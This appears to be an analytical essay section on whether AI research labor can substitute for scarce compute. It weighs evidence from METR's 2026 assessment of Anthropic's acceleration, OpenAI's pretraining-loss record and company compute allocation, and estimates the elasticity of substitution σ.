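The assumption that AI labor cannot affect the world's supply of compute is a good approximation for about one year and a tolerable one for two. It becomes doubtful after three years, because better chip designs should have reached the market in large numbers by then. It is wrong over decades, unless governments or public opposition stop the construction of new factories and power plants. These periods could be longer if AI spreads through the chip industry more slowly than it has through software, or shorter if robots improve faster than they have so far.

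The assumption is sound for forecasts of a software-driven acceleration, which mostly concern the first year after AI research is automated. It is much less suitable for the claim that scarce chips will keep progress slow in the long run, because research effort at the speed ceiling rises in proportion to compute, and compute grows even without help from AI labor. With the illustrative values used earlier (φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8), compute growth of 2.0- to 2.7-fold a year would sustain improvements in algorithms of about 2.5- to 3.8-fold a year, compared with a recent rate of about threefold. By this rough calculation, a company that had reached the ceiling would eventually fall back to something like today's pace of progress and stay there for as long as the supply of chips and power kept growing. The pace would be slower if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

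## What the surge of AI research labor in 2025 and 2026 has shown

In 2025 and 2026, AI research labor grew far faster than the supply of chips. If useful experiments were a tight bottleneck, AI progress should have stayed near its old pace despite the extra labor.

The period is an imperfect natural experiment because no similar company went without AI labor, several other things changed at the same time, and the companies hold most of the data.

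### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

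The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then.

| Version of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
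| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

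Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis would be the most informative part on substitution between labor and compute.

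Anthropic's own estimates were similar. It wrote in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated from one of its main indicators that progress had accelerated 1.97-fold. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

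The result surprised even some people who expect labor to make up for scarce compute. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity) on text that the models have not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use this loss to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

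The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical probability given to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
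| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), examines the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines to the losses, and the best fit puts the break between them in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

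This acceleration is surprising because steady growth in compute should have slowed progress. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

However, the factor of seven partly reflects a slow starting point. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, as much as three and a half years of progress at the old fitted rate. The models that followed GPT-4 therefore seem to have improved little on this measure until 2026. OpenAI made progress in other ways during those years. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

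Open-weight models also improve without a lower pretraining loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that capability among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% range 35–75%). If closed models are similar, pretraining loss misses about half of recent progress, and a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement is a much smaller acceleration in overall AI progress.

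The record also does not show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs, better algorithms or better data. Epoch AI had concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so a return to larger runs could have lowered the loss quickly without any help from AI researchers. However, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) wrote that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If that is true of OpenAI's pretraining, labor has been getting more out of each chip, as people who doubt the bottleneck predicted.

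### More activity than progress

The companies' reports on their own research show much larger changes in activity than in progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

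Researchers' productivity may have grown much less than their code output. For a rough estimate, suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on work that AI has not sped up. If the two combine as in a Cobb–Douglas function (σ = 1), eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 (√8) times as productive.

The amount of code is also evidence about σ between coding and other research work. If the two were useful only in fixed proportions (σ = 0), even instant coding would only double the amount of useful code, because researchers could at most double the time they spend on everything else. An eightfold increase therefore means that code can partly replace other work, that much of the new code is worth little, or, probably, both. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought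 the job would have taken a person four years, so without AI nobody would have done it.

Self-reported gains are higher. Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of 9% more research per index point on this figure, which is below the 15% that a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold. METR (2026), in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, had objected to a similar staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

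Anthropic also describes tests of particular research skills, which bear more directly on whether labor can save compute.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 3-fold (May 2025) | 52-fold (April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher who took a wrong turn | 51% of cases (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

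In the first test, labor clearly replaced compute, because code that runs 52 times as fast needs about a fiftieth of the chip time. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But the starting code evidently left plenty of room for improvement. AI companies have already optimized the code for their large training runs, so the same effort would save much less there.

The third test measures research judgment, but leniently, because Anthropic chose 129 moments where researchers had made decisions it already knew had turned out badly.

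In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, which is what skeptics expect of small-scale research.

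OpenAI's agents are also much better at some kinds of research work than at others. In its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If research requires both kinds of work, the agents' failures at inference coding limit how much their success at checking training runs can help.

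OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments by September, but OpenAI expects bottlenecks to matter and warned that overall progress probably would not increase as much as these measures did. Anthropic similarly describes large-scale research as depending mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets the results.

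### What the speed-up implies about σ

A large gap between activity and progress does not by itself show that compute is a tight bottleneck, because several steps between the two reduce the gain even at σ = 1. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward through these steps from METR's finding. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

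1. AI capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
2. Software progress depends on both labor and experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, the speed-up of labor has to be the square of the speed-up of software, or 4- to 9-fold.
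3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the speed-up of labor has to keep growing, and Cotra's rough guess is that it is now about 10-fold.

She finds that this agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate that the newest internal models speed them up about 12-fold. But she assumed σ = 1, so the agreement can support that value only if the 12-fold figure is right.

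The calculation can also start from the reported gains in labor. The next table shows the overall pace of progress implied by each σ, as a multiple of the old pace. It assumes that half of progress comes from software, that experiment compute has kept growing at its old rate, and that labor and compute have equal weights. It leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up of research labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
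|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (calculated from the amount of code) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 times (March poll) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 12 times (informal reports) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 3.0 | no limit | no limit |

METR's main estimate is that the pace of progress rose to 1.9 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. With a 12-fold speed-up of labor, that implies a σ slightly below 0.7, the value Erdil and Barnett use. With a fourfold speed-up, it implies a σ of about 8, well above even Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58. The same acceleration therefore implies that labor and physical inputs are either complements or very strong substitutes, depending on which self-report of the labor speed-up is more accurate.

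Values of σ at the low end of the range fit METR's central estimates less well. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labor would raise the pace to only 1.5 times the old one, and at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, to about 1.2 times. If METR's central estimates are right and experiment compute stayed on trend, Anthropic did not face such a tight bottleneck in 2026. But METR's lower figure of 1.4, with the same 80% due to AI, would mean a pace of 1.3 times the old one, which could happen at σ = 0.5 if labor sped up fourfold.

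### Other explanations for the acceleration

Experiment compute may have grown faster than trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for research. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

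Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor and research compute both grew by the same factor relative to their old trends, labor would account for 55% of the resulting gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI labor. METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because a company can run many more experiments without making its final training runs larger. However, Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR's staff saw internal data that they could not publish.

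His argument also makes the period a weaker test of substitution. If Anthropic increased experiments and labor together, research effort would have risen by the same amount whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ).

Another possible cause is a new training method. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore roughly doubled once, and the industry as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. On this view, Anthropic's models sped up later because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

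This explanation fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers. It also fits an analysis by Epoch AI, which found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump in performance and a rate of improvement two to three times that of other models. METR accepts that factors other than AI labor contributed in late 2025. It claims that AI is the main reason progress is still fast, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that claim.

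The acceleration could also be partly a one-time gain. Mowshowitz notes that the data on Anthropic's released models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and no change in the trend. Adding unreleased models rules out that reading. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. Since Mythos is in a larger class of models than Anthropic's earlier ones, the jump may come more from its size than from faster research.

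Even a lasting rise in the trend does not rule out a ceiling. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, the pace could rise to three times its old level before levelling off. Anthropic's current pace is well below that ceiling, so the period cannot show whether the next tenfold increase in AI labor will help as much as the last.

The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers. Companies can build automatic checks most easily for these tasks, so reinforcement learning improves AI's performance on them most. Progress may have been slower on the parts of research that are hard to score, such as deciding which problems matter. If so, AI's ability to do research has grown less than its scores suggest, and future speed-ups will be smaller than the trend implies.

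### How a company divides its compute

A company's use of its own chips offers another clue to σ, because it has to choose between running experiments and running AI researchers. Let E be the compute it spends on experiments and x the compute it spends on AI labor, with a fixed total. If each unit of x supplies A units of research labor, the CES formula with equal weights gives

Y = [½·E^ρ + ½·(A·x)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

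At the best division, moving one more chip from one use to the other gains nothing, so both uses have the same marginal value:

E^(ρ − 1) = A^ρ·x^(ρ − 1)

Collecting E and x on one side gives (E/x)^(ρ − 1) = A^ρ. Since ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, raising both sides to the power −σ gives

E/x = A^(1 − σ)

When AI labor becomes more efficient, each chip that runs it does more work, which is a reason to run more AI researchers. But the company also needs fewer chips for the same amount of labor, which frees some for experiments. If σ is below 1, the second effect is stronger, because extra labor is worth little without more experiments. The table shows what happens when chips start evenly split between AI labor and experiments and AI labor becomes 100 times as efficient.

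| σ | Best ratio of experiments to AI labor (E/x) | AI labor's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.58 | 0.0007 | 99.9% |

Moving chips to experiments also eases the bottleneck. At σ = 0.7, making labor 100 times as efficient raises research effort 3.7-fold if the chips stay evenly split, but 4.8-fold if the company shifts them toward experiments. The speed ceiling doubles from 5 to 10, because almost all the chips run experiments when labor is extremely efficient.

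OpenAI's figures seem to favor substitution. The share of its research compute that ran coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If research labor and compute were complements, the share going to AI labor should fall as that labor becomes more efficient. Researchers' budgets have grown too. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen.

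But the 100-fold increase is too large for the formula to explain. At σ = 2.58, AI labor would have had to become at least 18 times as efficient within those six months. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, which is only 1.6-fold in six months. At that rate, σ would have to be about 11 to explain the increase, far above any estimate in the debate.

AI labor's share of compute more likely grew because AI took over tasks that people used to do, which raises the share at any σ. Suppose every experiment takes 1,000 GPU-hours and exactly 100 hours of labor, so that labor cannot replace experiments (σ = 0), and an hour of AI labor uses one GPU-hour. If AI does one of the 100 hours and people do the rest, AI labor takes 0.1% of the company's research compute. If AI does all 100 hours, it takes 9.1%, a 91-fold increase, even though each experiment still takes 1,000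 GPU-hours.

The share of research compute spent on AI labor could be better evidence about σ once AI has taken over nearly all research tasks. If AI labor complements experiments, its share should then fall as it becomes more efficient. If it substitutes for them, its share should rise.
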